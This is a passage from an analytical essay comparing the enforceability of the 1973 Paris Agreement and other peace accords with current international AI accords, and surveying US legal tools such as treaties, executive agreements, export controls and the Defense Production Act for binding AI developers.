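The State Department's Legal Adviser, Monroe Leigh, opposed Clark's resolution at the same hearings. He cited a ceasefire as one of the clearest examples of an agreement a President may make alone, because the parties must time it "to the hour and minute". A treaty debate in 1973 would have taken weeks or months, while fighting continued and American prisoners stayed in North Vietnam. Nixon could have announced a temporary truce and submitted the rest of the terms to the Senate, but Hanoi would not have known whether it had a deal until the Senate voted.

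Although Leigh was defending presidential power, he accepted that the Senate and the House could each withhold funds from any international agreement. He also accepted that a President could not promise a foreign country that Congress would pay unless Congress had already authorised the promise, and that even then Congress could reverse itself. Only the Senate votes on consent to a treaty, and its consent would have left both chambers free to pass the same bans in 1973. Both the bombing of North Vietnam and the aid that Article 21 offered it needed appropriations. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Vietnam and Congress* recounts that Hanoi insisted Nixon had spelled out the aid in another secret letter, and Congress refused to provide that money too.

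Senate consent to the 1973 Paris Agreement would also not have covered the American promise to punish violations, because Nixon made that promise only in his letters. To commit the United States to fight, he would have needed a separate defence treaty with South Vietnam or a statute authorising force, and the voting record suggests that he would have got neither. A treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote, and that summer more than four-fifths of the senators voting backed the bills that cut off the money. Those margins overstate the opposition somewhat, since the bills contained much else, and senators may have been more willing to threaten Hanoi in January, when it still held prisoners. Even so, the gap between those votes and the support a treaty needed is very large.

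Nixon also had five months after the signing to resume bombing North Vietnam before Congress barred it by statute. He did not, even though he knew that Hanoi was breaking the ban on reinforcements. Until the end of March, he held back because Hanoi still had American prisoners. After that, Watergate, public weariness with the war and the prospect of a fight with Congress must have weighed on him. A Senate vote in January might have made that fight less likely, but it would not have changed Watergate or the public's weariness.

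Consent would have done even less to restrain the Vietnamese parties. The agreement already bound them under international law, and a Senate vote would not have stopped either side from fighting. North Vietnam did not regard its soldiers in the South as a foreign army, because it considered Vietnam one country. Thieu had accepted the terms under threat and had his own reasons to go on fighting for territory.

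### Whether Nixon and Kissinger expected it to last

The causal premise assumes that someone in Washington was trying to make the agreement work and lacked only political backing. Historians disagree about that.

Kissinger argued in his memoirs that the agreement could have held if Watergate had not crippled the presidency and Congress had allowed the United States to enforce it and keep Saigon supplied. Lord partly supported this account, recalling that bombing was the planned response to a major offensive. He also condemned Congress for virtually ending aid to South Vietnam, but this was an overstatement. By Time's count, Congress had appropriated $4.9 billion in military aid to Saigon since fiscal 1973, though this was not enough to replace every weapon lost or used.

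The political scientist Larry Berman argues that Nixon and Kissinger expected the agreement to fail and meant to exploit the failure. In the Wilson Center's *Negotiating With the Enemy*, an interview about his book *No Peace, No Honor*, he said they planned to resume B-52 bombing once the prisoners were home and continue it through 1976. According to Berman, they thought the public would rally behind the President if the enemy broke a signed agreement, and that Congress would then have to provide the money. Berman reports that Kissinger promised Le Duc Tho he would press Thieu to release political prisoners, then flew to Saigon and told Thieu to keep them as leverage over the North's troops. If so, Kissinger was encouraging a breach before the agreement existed. This is good evidence that he expected violations, but weaker evidence that he wanted them.

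Berman also says that the two men liked to compare the agreement with the Korean armistice of 1953, whose terms hardly anyone knew but which everyone believed the United States could enforce. The comparison was flawed because American troops had stayed in South Korea, while the 1973 Paris Agreement required them to leave Vietnam.

Jeffrey Kimball, a historian of Nixon's war policy, argues that Nixon and Kissinger came to accept that South Vietnam might well fall and wanted a "decent interval" between the American departure and the defeat, long enough for Washington to escape blame. His evidence includes a handwritten note by Kissinger, in the briefing book for his secret trip to Beijing in July 1971, that the United States wanted such an interval. *Peace in Our Time*, a review of Berman's book in The Nation, credits Kimball and others with having made several of Berman's points earlier. But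 Berman argues that Nixon planned to go on bombing indefinitely to keep the Saigon government in power, whereas Kimball argues that he was prepared to let it fall.

Pierre Asselin, who used Vietnamese as well as American archives for *A Bitter Peace* (2002), gives more weight to Hanoi. He argues that by January 1973 both governments were under so much pressure that they signed a vague and largely unworkable text to meet their most urgent needs.

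These accounts are partly compatible, since Nixon could have hoped that Saigon would survive, planned to bomb if it was in danger, and prepared himself for failure. But they have different implications for the Senate. If Asselin is right, the Senate would have been consenting to terms that neither side could carry out. If Kimball is right, its consent would have made an exit more dignified. On Berman's account, Nixon needed to keep Congress from debating the question until the bombing had resumed, so an honest debate would have wrecked his plan. Congress could have saved the agreement only on Kissinger's account, by funding its enforcement, which it could have done without treating the text as a treaty.

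### The Kellogg–Briand Pact

In January 1929, the Senate consented by 85 votes to 1 to an earlier peace agreement, the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. Its parties, which included Germany, Italy and Japan, renounced war as an instrument of national policy.

The Kellogg-Briand Pact had no enforcement provision, and senators supported it partly for that reason. The Foreign Relations Committee reported that it did not oblige the United States to act against a state that broke it. When Japan seized Manchuria in September 1931, the United States refused to recognise the conquest, but Japan kept the territory. Within ten years most of the parties were at war with one another.

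The Allies did rely on the Kellogg-Briand Pact after 1945, when they prosecuted German and Japanese leaders for waging aggressive war. The pact's failure to prevent war does not prove that consent never helps an agreement survive, but it does show that even overwhelming consent is not enough when no party will make the sacrifices needed to stop a violator. In 1929 the Senate approved a promise of peace without a promise to enforce it, and it would probably have done the same if it had taken up the 1973 Paris Agreement.

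### What carries over to AI

Nixon's difficulty with enforcement could recur in an AI accord. If the penalty for a breach depends on one President's willingness to act, or on money that Congress has not provided, the other parties are relying on a promise like those in Nixon's letters to Thieu. Before signing, they should find out who has approved the penalty and who can cancel it. A Senate vote on the accord's text would make the penalty more dependable only if the text contained it and Congress also provided the powers and funds to impose it.

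The collapse of the ceasefire is a poor guide to how developers will behave. North and South Vietnam each had an army, claimed the right to govern the same people and stood to lose power if the other side won. No higher authority could make them keep the agreement. A developer, by contrast, has offices, bank accounts and data centres within some government's jurisdiction, and that government can fine it, sue it or order it to stop. Congress could make a company's promise legally binding through an ordinary statute, without a treaty or a two-thirds Senate vote.

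An AI accord between rival governments would be closer to the Vietnamese case, because neither government could take the other to a court with power to bind it. But the United States and China would not be fighting over the same villages when the accord took effect, as the Vietnamese sides were. They could also carry out their obligations in stages, as Washington and Hanoi did when they exchanged troop withdrawals for prisoner releases. That exchange worked without a Senate vote.

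## What governments have agreed on AI, and in what legal form

The United States and China have not agreed on any staged exchange of that kind for AI. Their AI accords are non-binding, as are most of those between other governments. The main exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, drafted as a binding treaty, but by late October 2026 too few signatories had ratified it for it to take effect. None of the accords in the table places a legal duty directly on a developer.

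| Accord | Who joined | Who is meant to act | Main content | Legal form and wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 countries and the EU | Developers | Eleven actions on testing, security and transparency | Non-binding; "voluntary guidance" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Governments, with a call to developers | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI | Non-binding; "resolve", "affirm", "encourage" |
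| Council of Europe convention, opened for signature September 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Governments, which must also address risks from companies | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those that ratify, once in force; "shall" |
| US-China statement in Lima, November 2024 | The United States and China | The two governments | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Non-binding; the leaders "affirmed the need" |
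| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or the UK | Mainly governments | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Non-binding |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Mainly governments | Wider access to AI and its benefits | Non-binding; its initiatives are expressly voluntary |
| US-China outcome, September 2026 | The United States and China, in separate texts | The two governments | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Non-binding; "agree", but no signed text or entry into force |

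### The summit declarations and the G7 code

The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In it, governments "resolve" to cooperate on safety research and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They also "affirm" that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. This is an opinion about who is responsible, so a developer that ignored it would break no rule. The declaration also has no procedure for ratification or entry into force.

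The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, addressed developers more directly. Two days before the Bletchley summit, its leaders published a code of conduct negotiated under the name of the Hiroshima Process. Under the code, developers should, among other things, look for dangers before and after releasing a model, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft and help users identify AI-generated content. These are the most detailed instructions for developers in any of these accords, but the code is one of the weakest in law. The leaders called it "voluntary guidance" and did not promise to make their own companies follow it. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published voluntary reports in which developers explain how they apply the code.

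The May 2024 summit in Seoul produced voluntary commitments from companies and statements by governments. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the UK declined to sign the final statement. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The refusals had no legal effect, because the statement did not bind the countries that signed it. They suggest that governments expect even a non-binding text to cause them some difficulty, perhaps because critics can use it to criticize them.

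A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration. More countries joined it than the Paris statement, but it contained no concrete commitments to limit the risks of frontier AI. Its initiatives mostly concerned access to computing power, skills and useful applications, and the governments labelled them voluntary.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a much narrower statement, affirming that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the statement mattered mainly because China joined. The leaders expressed a shared view but did not promise to inspect each other's systems or change their own.

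### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, after negotiations that also included the EU and 11 non-member countries, among them the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

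The wording supports this. The Bletchley governments "resolve" and "encourage", while each party to the convention "shall" adopt or maintain laws or other measures to carry it out. The convention also has rules for ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. It leaves disputes to negotiation rather than a special court, and calls for parties to report on their progress to a conference of all the members.

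The hardest question in the negotiations was whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States wanted to leave them out unless a country chose to include them, while the EU wanted them covered. Under the compromise in Article 3, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. It must formally declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change that choice later.

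Three signatories had made such a declaration by late October 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces them. Norway took the first option in a single sentence that did not explain how it would do so. The EU also took the first option, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and said it would meet the obligation through its existing AI Act. Ukraine took the second option and promised "other appropriate measures", without naming any. All three declarations satisfy Article 3, yet a developer could face detailed legal duties under one and possibly no new duties under another.

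The convention binds the government, whichever option it picks. A developer has to comply only with the laws its government already has or later passes. The AI Act applies to companies in the EU whether or not the convention takes effect.

The convention also leaves out much of what a frontier developer does. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore comply fully without regulating how a company trains a powerful model or uses it in the laboratory. That is a serious gap if the main worry is an accident before release. The drafters were mostly concerned with other harms, such as discrimination by a system that decides who gets a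 loan or a welfare payment.

### Who has ratified it

The convention has the strongest legal form of any AI accord. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and had 21 signatories by June 2026, when Albania signed. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had already consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

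According to BABL AI, five signatories have to ratify the convention, including three member countries of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless one of them does, the three will have to come from the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if enough of them ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

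The Biden administration signed the AI convention for the United States on the day it opened for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no American ratification or withdrawal since then. Signing does not make a country a party, but under a widely accepted rule of international law, a signatory should avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. In 2019, the first Trump administration gave notice that the United States would not join the Arms Trade Treaty. There is no sign of a similar notice for the AI convention, so the American signature still stands, with almost no practical effect.

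The United States looks unlikely to ratify, with or without the Senate's consent, while the Trump administration opposes international governance of AI. It has also made no declaration on private companies. If it did ratify, it would presumably choose "other appropriate measures", given its position in the negotiations, and it could argue that existing American law already provided them.

### The US-China talks before September 2026

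The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and a regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The channel ended when the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because the officials on both sides were generalists who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. The change of president surely mattered too, since Trump had no reason to protect a non-binding channel that Biden had set up.

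Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their Beijing summit on 14 and 15 May 2026. According to Asia Society, Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington issued no matching statement. On 17 May, the White House published its own list of results, a *Fact Sheet* (2026) that opened with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded in its review of the summit, *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), that it had led to few major new deals.

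The official record does not support claims on some web pages that the US and China signed a binding AI safety pact in January or May 2026. After the Beijing summit, Asia Society still counted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The summit produced a plan for talks on AI, which only one of the governments announced at first.

### The September 2026 outcome in two versions

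Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and this time both governments announced the dialogue, but they did not publish a joint text. The American version is one item in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. The Chinese version is the seventh item in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), released by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

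| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
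| Duties for developers | None | None |

The US and Chinese accounts agree on substance and differ most clearly over what to call AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese government kept writing "AI" in its English text. This difference has no practical importance, but it confirms that each government wrote its own account, so they would have no common document to interpret if they later disputed what they had promised.

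Both versions use the verb "agree", which the State Department tells its drafters to keep out of non-binding texts. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that even the minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain amounted to a binding agreement, but the foreign ministers had signed those minutes, which recorded specific commitments about taking a dispute to court. The September outcome has no signatures, entry-into-force date or withdrawal terms, and neither government appears to regard it as a treaty. "Agree" is better read here as meaning only that the two leaders shared the same view.

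In the same Chinese document, the two militaries "agree to conclude" a more formal instrument, a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication, as soon as possible. There is no such promise for AI.

Even if the outcome were binding, it would only require the U.S. and Chinese governments to hold talks and set up a channel. It would place no obligations on developers, because neither version mentions companies, models or safety tests. The governments would not have to use the channel, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. A government that kept quiet about a dangerous failure at one of its companies could therefore plausibly deny violating the agreement.

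The channel could still be useful in a fast-moving crisis, whatever its legal status. A government that sees signs of an AI-driven attack needs to know quickly whether the other side launched it or has lost control of a system, and a known contact could help it find out. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, but analysts it cited thought such working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The channel can do this only if the two governments agree on who answers and which kinds of incident it covers.

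Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, quickly set limits on the dialogue's scope. He supported talks but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

### Trump's October remarks and the Shenzhen meeting

At the September summit, Trump said he did not want to add new guardrails because he wished to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By 2 October he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He also announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord that he and six American technology executives had signed on 29 September.

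Those remarks did not breach the September outcome, whose only promises on safety cooperation were to talk and to open a channel. The dialogue also continued. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had handled the incident channel in the talks before the summit, set out a fuller agenda in a speech in New York. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would take the dialogue forward.

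The leaders met there on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment is much broader than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because Bessent's wording would allow a person to approve a list of targets without reading it, which is involvement but hardly control. Nine days after the meeting, when Udinmwen (2026) reported on the understanding in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how it would work in practice.

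The Shenzhen understanding changes little for developers. It concerns how armed forces make decisions, and although a company that sells AI to the military might eventually see it reflected in a contract, nothing requires that. Disputes over AI chips and export controls, the main commercial quarrel, remained unresolved after the meeting, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

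It is unclear whether the two governments held the round of dialogue talks they had scheduled for November or counted the leaders' meeting as that round. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to set up.

If officials do start comparing test methods, the American side will be limited by its lack of authority over developers. Most of the US government's expertise in testing frontier models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body in the Commerce Department. Asia Society notes that the center cannot license a model or stop its release, and that all its arrangements with developers are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for assessing models with advanced cyber capabilities, but it only encourages developers to give the government access,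 for up to 30 days before release. American negotiators could therefore promise Beijing that a model would be tested before release only if its developer agreed or Congress gave them the power to require it. China has a similar difficulty, since many agencies share responsibility and none is clearly in charge of assessing frontier risks.

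## How an international accord could reach a private developer

If the United States and China agreed to test models before release, the agreement would bind the two governments, not OpenAI or Anthropic. It would lead to a legal duty for a company only if four conditions were met: the United States takes on an international obligation, someone in the federal government has authority under American law to carry it out, Congress or an agency writes a rule addressed to companies, and a court or agency can penalise a company that breaks the rule. Congress can also regulate developers without any international obligation, in which case only the last three conditions apply.

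The Chemical Weapons Convention illustrates each step by which a treaty can reach private parties. The Senate consented to it in April 1997, and it required each government to ban chemical weapons within its territory. Congress passed the law applying it to people and companies only in October 1998. That law made chemical companies file reports and admit inspectors, and set prison terms and fines. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court noted that the convention placed obligations only on governments, and held that the statute did not cover the defendant, who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's doorknob and mailbox. A treaty's effect on private parties can therefore depend on how judges read the statute that implements it.

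### Medellín v. Texas and the limits of Senate consent

Texas sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for his part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The police had not told him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, to see whether this failure had harmed them. In 2005 President George W. Bush declared that state courts would comply, but the Texas courts refused.

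In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. The Senate had consented to the treaties involved, and nobody disputed that the International Court of Justice's ruling bound the United States. But under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions, and the majority read this as a promise that governments would act later, not as an order to judges. Congress had passed no law to carry out the promise, and President Bush could not enforce the ruling himself, because a President cannot turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law on his own authority. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its obligation.

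A court would be unlikely to treat an AI treaty as a rule for companies, because treaties of this kind usually tell governments to adopt measures, as the Council of Europe's convention does. Negotiators could try to write a self-executing treaty, but American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a crime or spend public money without a statute. The three dissenters in Medellín would have applied a more practical test, asking whether judges could apply the treaty's terms directly. A numerical limit might pass that test, but the treaty would still not give any agency the staff or legal power to measure what a developer was doing.

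### Executive agreements in American courts

The Supreme Court has several times given domestic legal effect to executive agreements made without a Senate vote. Two of the cases arose from President Franklin Roosevelt's recognition of the Soviet Union in 1933, when the Soviet government transferred to the United States its claims to nationalised Russian property in America. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the federal government sued for money that a Russian metal works had deposited with August Belmont, a New York banker. The Court held that the suit could proceed whatever New York's policy was, and that the transfer had not needed Senate consent. In *United States v. Pink* (1942), it applied the same reasoning to the New York assets of a Russian insurance company and held that such agreements have a "similar dignity" to treaties.

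Both rulings relied on the President's power to recognise foreign governments, because Roosevelt had settled the claims as part of recognition. They decided who was entitled to existing assets and did not regulate how an American business operated.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) went further, because an American company lost its right to sue. To end the hostage crisis with Iran, the United States had agreed to stop lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a tribunal in The Hague. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it more than $3 million. The Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allowed the President to cancel court orders that tied up Iranian assets. No statute expressly allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but Congress had accepted such settlements for decades, and the Court treated that as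 approval. The Court stressed that it was not recognising a general power to settle claims.

In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court relied on an executive agreement to strike down a California law. The law required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust victims and their heirs. The Clinton administration had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a German compensation fund. The agreement did not expressly override state laws, but the Court found, by five votes to four, that California's law interfered with the President's policy. The ruling relieved insurers of a state requirement without imposing a new one. An executive agreement on AI might therefore displace a conflicting state law more easily than it could bind a developer.

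In Medellín the Court said its claims-settlement cases involved "a narrow set of circumstances" and refused to extend them. A lower court had earlier taken a stricter view of an agreement that tried to control private trade. In 1948 Canada agreed with the United States to let only seed potatoes across the border and to make importers promise not to sell them for eating. The US government sued a Virginia importer, Guy W. Capps, Inc., for breaking that promise. In 1953 a federal appeals court held the agreement void because Congress had not authorised it and had set out a different procedure for limiting imports. In 1955 the Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds, without ruling on the agreement.

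The general limit on presidential orders to industry comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman had his Commerce Secretary seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. In a concurring opinion that later courts have followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will. A President who ordered a developer to stop training a model, citing only an executive agreement, would at best be in Jackson's uncertain category.

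### Consumers Union v. Kissinger

Foreign steel companies once limited their exports at the US government's request, and the litigation over their promises is the closest precedent for voluntary commitments by AI developers. Steel imports, mostly from Japan and western Europe, had risen more than tenfold between 1958 and 1968, and members of Congress had introduced bills for mandatory quotas. The State Department feared that quotas would provoke retaliation and be hard to remove. It also expected that agreements with the foreign governments would cause those governments political trouble, so its officials negotiated with the producers instead, from June to December 1968.

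The Japanese and European steel producers' associations wrote to the Secretary of State that they intended to limit their shipments to fixed tonnages from 1969 to 1971. In May 1972 they renewed the limits for three years, and British producers joined. Japan's limit for 1972 was about 6.5 million short tons and the Europeans' about 8 million, and both limits were to rise by 2.5 per cent in each of the next two years. The letters also set limits for particular products, such as stainless steel. In return, the producers expected the US government to consult them about problems and not to impose its own restrictions.

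Consumers Union, which tests products for American consumers, sued the State Department and the producers. It argued that officials had regulated foreign trade, a power the Constitution gives to Congress, without following the procedures in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The Act required steps such as an investigation and public hearings before a President restricted imports. In *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for the government by two votes to one.

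Judge Carl McGowan's majority opinion upheld the arrangement because nobody could enforce it. The letters were statements of intent, and "the Executive has no sanctions to invoke" against a producer that shipped too much. The statutory procedures applied only to restrictions with legal force, so they did not apply here. The President could still impose restrictions later, and Congress could still legislate. McGowan compared the talks to the way all presidents warn industries that they will act, or seek the power to act, unless the industry changes course voluntarily. Judge John Danaher, concurring, called the arrangement nothing more than "jawboning."

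Judge Harold Leventhal dissented. He thought the letters recorded a bargain, since companies do not give up sales for nothing, and that the limits affected trade much as official quotas would. He also pointed out that the producers had acted as if bound. When Japanese companies exceeded their limit in 1969, they accepted a matching cut for 1970, and they did the same after exceeding it in 1972. Leventhal quoted Jackson's opinion in Youngstown and warned of a "dangerous doctrine": if detailed letters were no different from general appeals, a President could make such deals with every industry and bypass Congress each time.

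The majority cited the same overshipments in support of its own view, because customs officers had never turned the extra steel away. Leventhal seems right about how the arrangement worked, and McGowan about its legal force. The ruling means that a President may ask AI developers for detailed promises without going to Congress, but only while those promises remain unenforceable. If the government claimed a power to punish a developer for breaking a promise, it could no longer rely on the argument that won the steel case.

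The government's position was also stronger with steel than it would be with AI. Foreign steel had to pass through American customs, where officials could have stopped it if Congress had told them to. An American developer that trains a model in an American data centre does not have to take it through customs.

### The antitrust problem and Congress's answer

Competitors who agree to sell less may violate the Sherman Act, which outlaws agreements that restrain trade. Consumers Union originally sued on this ground too, but permanently dropped the claim before trial. The district judge nevertheless declared that the President could not exempt the steel arrangements from antitrust law, and added that there were "very serious questions" about their legality. The D.C. Circuit set the declaration aside because the claim was no longer in the case, and expressed no view on whether the producers had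 broken the law. The Justice Department said it had never promised the producers immunity.

Congress settled the question of antitrust liability for voluntary steel export limits in the Trade Act of 1974. The provision, now codified as *Voluntary limitations on exports of steel to United States*, protects anyone who negotiated or carried out such an arrangement from federal and state antitrust penalties. It covers only arrangements made at the Secretary of State's request that ended by 1 January 1975, two days before the Act became law. It therefore protected the steel producers but gave future presidents no way to protect other companies.

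In September 1984 the Reagan administration went back to Congress for the powers it lacked, promising to support legislation to make voluntary steel agreements "enforceable at our borders", according to the Reagan Library (1984). Congress responded with the Steel Import Stabilization Act, which let the President enforce bilateral steel arrangements. Keeping that power depended on the American industry's efforts to modernise, as the Senate Finance Committee's *The Steel Trade Liberalization Program Implementation Act* (1989) explains. Textiles already had such a system. At the end of 1973 the United States had 36 agreements with other governments on textile imports, and officials could stop shipments above the quotas, according to *Economic and Foreign Policy Effects of Voluntary Restraint Agreements*, a government report of the time.

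Rival AI developers could run an antitrust risk if they agreed with one another to delay releases or train smaller models. A request from the White House would not necessarily protect them. Separate promises to the government would be safer than a joint one, although customers could still argue that the companies had coordinated.

### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the most forceful action the US government has taken against a developer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026)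 reports that they were unavailable for 18 days, until public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, an online law journal, Commerce has fairly often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to the use of a model was new. In July, the head of Commerce's export control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

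The order's legal basis is uncertain. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who sends a question to a model receives only an answer, not the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the export control bureau's own 2016 statement that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, yet its order covered foreigners of every nationality. The department's best reply is that users can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein considered the authority "plausible". A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

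The government has a much stronger case for controlling model weights. Sending them abroad, or giving a foreign employee direct access, probably releases the technology. Export controls can therefore restrict who outside the United States uses an American model and which foreigners help to build it, but they do not give the Commerce Department a general power to stop Americans from training a model at home.

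### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to keep renewing most of its powers. The Act lets a President allocate materials and facilities for national defence, demand information about an industry, and make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders. In October 2023 President Biden used the information power to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but his order did not limit those runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

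A President might try to use the allocation power to take computing capacity from a developer and give it to the military. Nobody has tested this in court. The Act places restrictions on using that power to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, and a judge might doubt that the government needed the computers if its aim was to keep them idle.

The Defense Production Act also partly addresses the antitrust problem. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements under government supervision for defence purposes. In 1975 Congress added a "host of administrative procedures" to make those agreements more open, according to a memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Developers could use Section 708 to agree on limits to training if the government justified the limits on defence grounds, but the government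 could not force them to join.

IEEPA lets a President block or restrict certain foreign-related transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual foreign threat. Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. It held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

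The ruling left in place the power to block transactions. The dissent, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, noted that nobody disputed a President's power to impose quotas or total embargoes on imports in an emergency. The government could stop a foreign investor from funding a developer, or prohibit an American cloud company from serving a Chinese laboratory. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act protects trade in "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Judges who did not read "regulate" to include tariffs are also unlikely to read a law about foreign transactions as authorizing limits on domestic training.

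### Procurement and the June 2026 executive order

The government can also write safety terms into its purchasing contracts, and a developer that signs one has to keep them. It can also stop doing business with a company. Since February 2026 the Defense Department has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. These measures can be expensive for a company that wants federal work, but they do not make it illegal to train or release a model, and a developer with enough private customers can refuse the terms.

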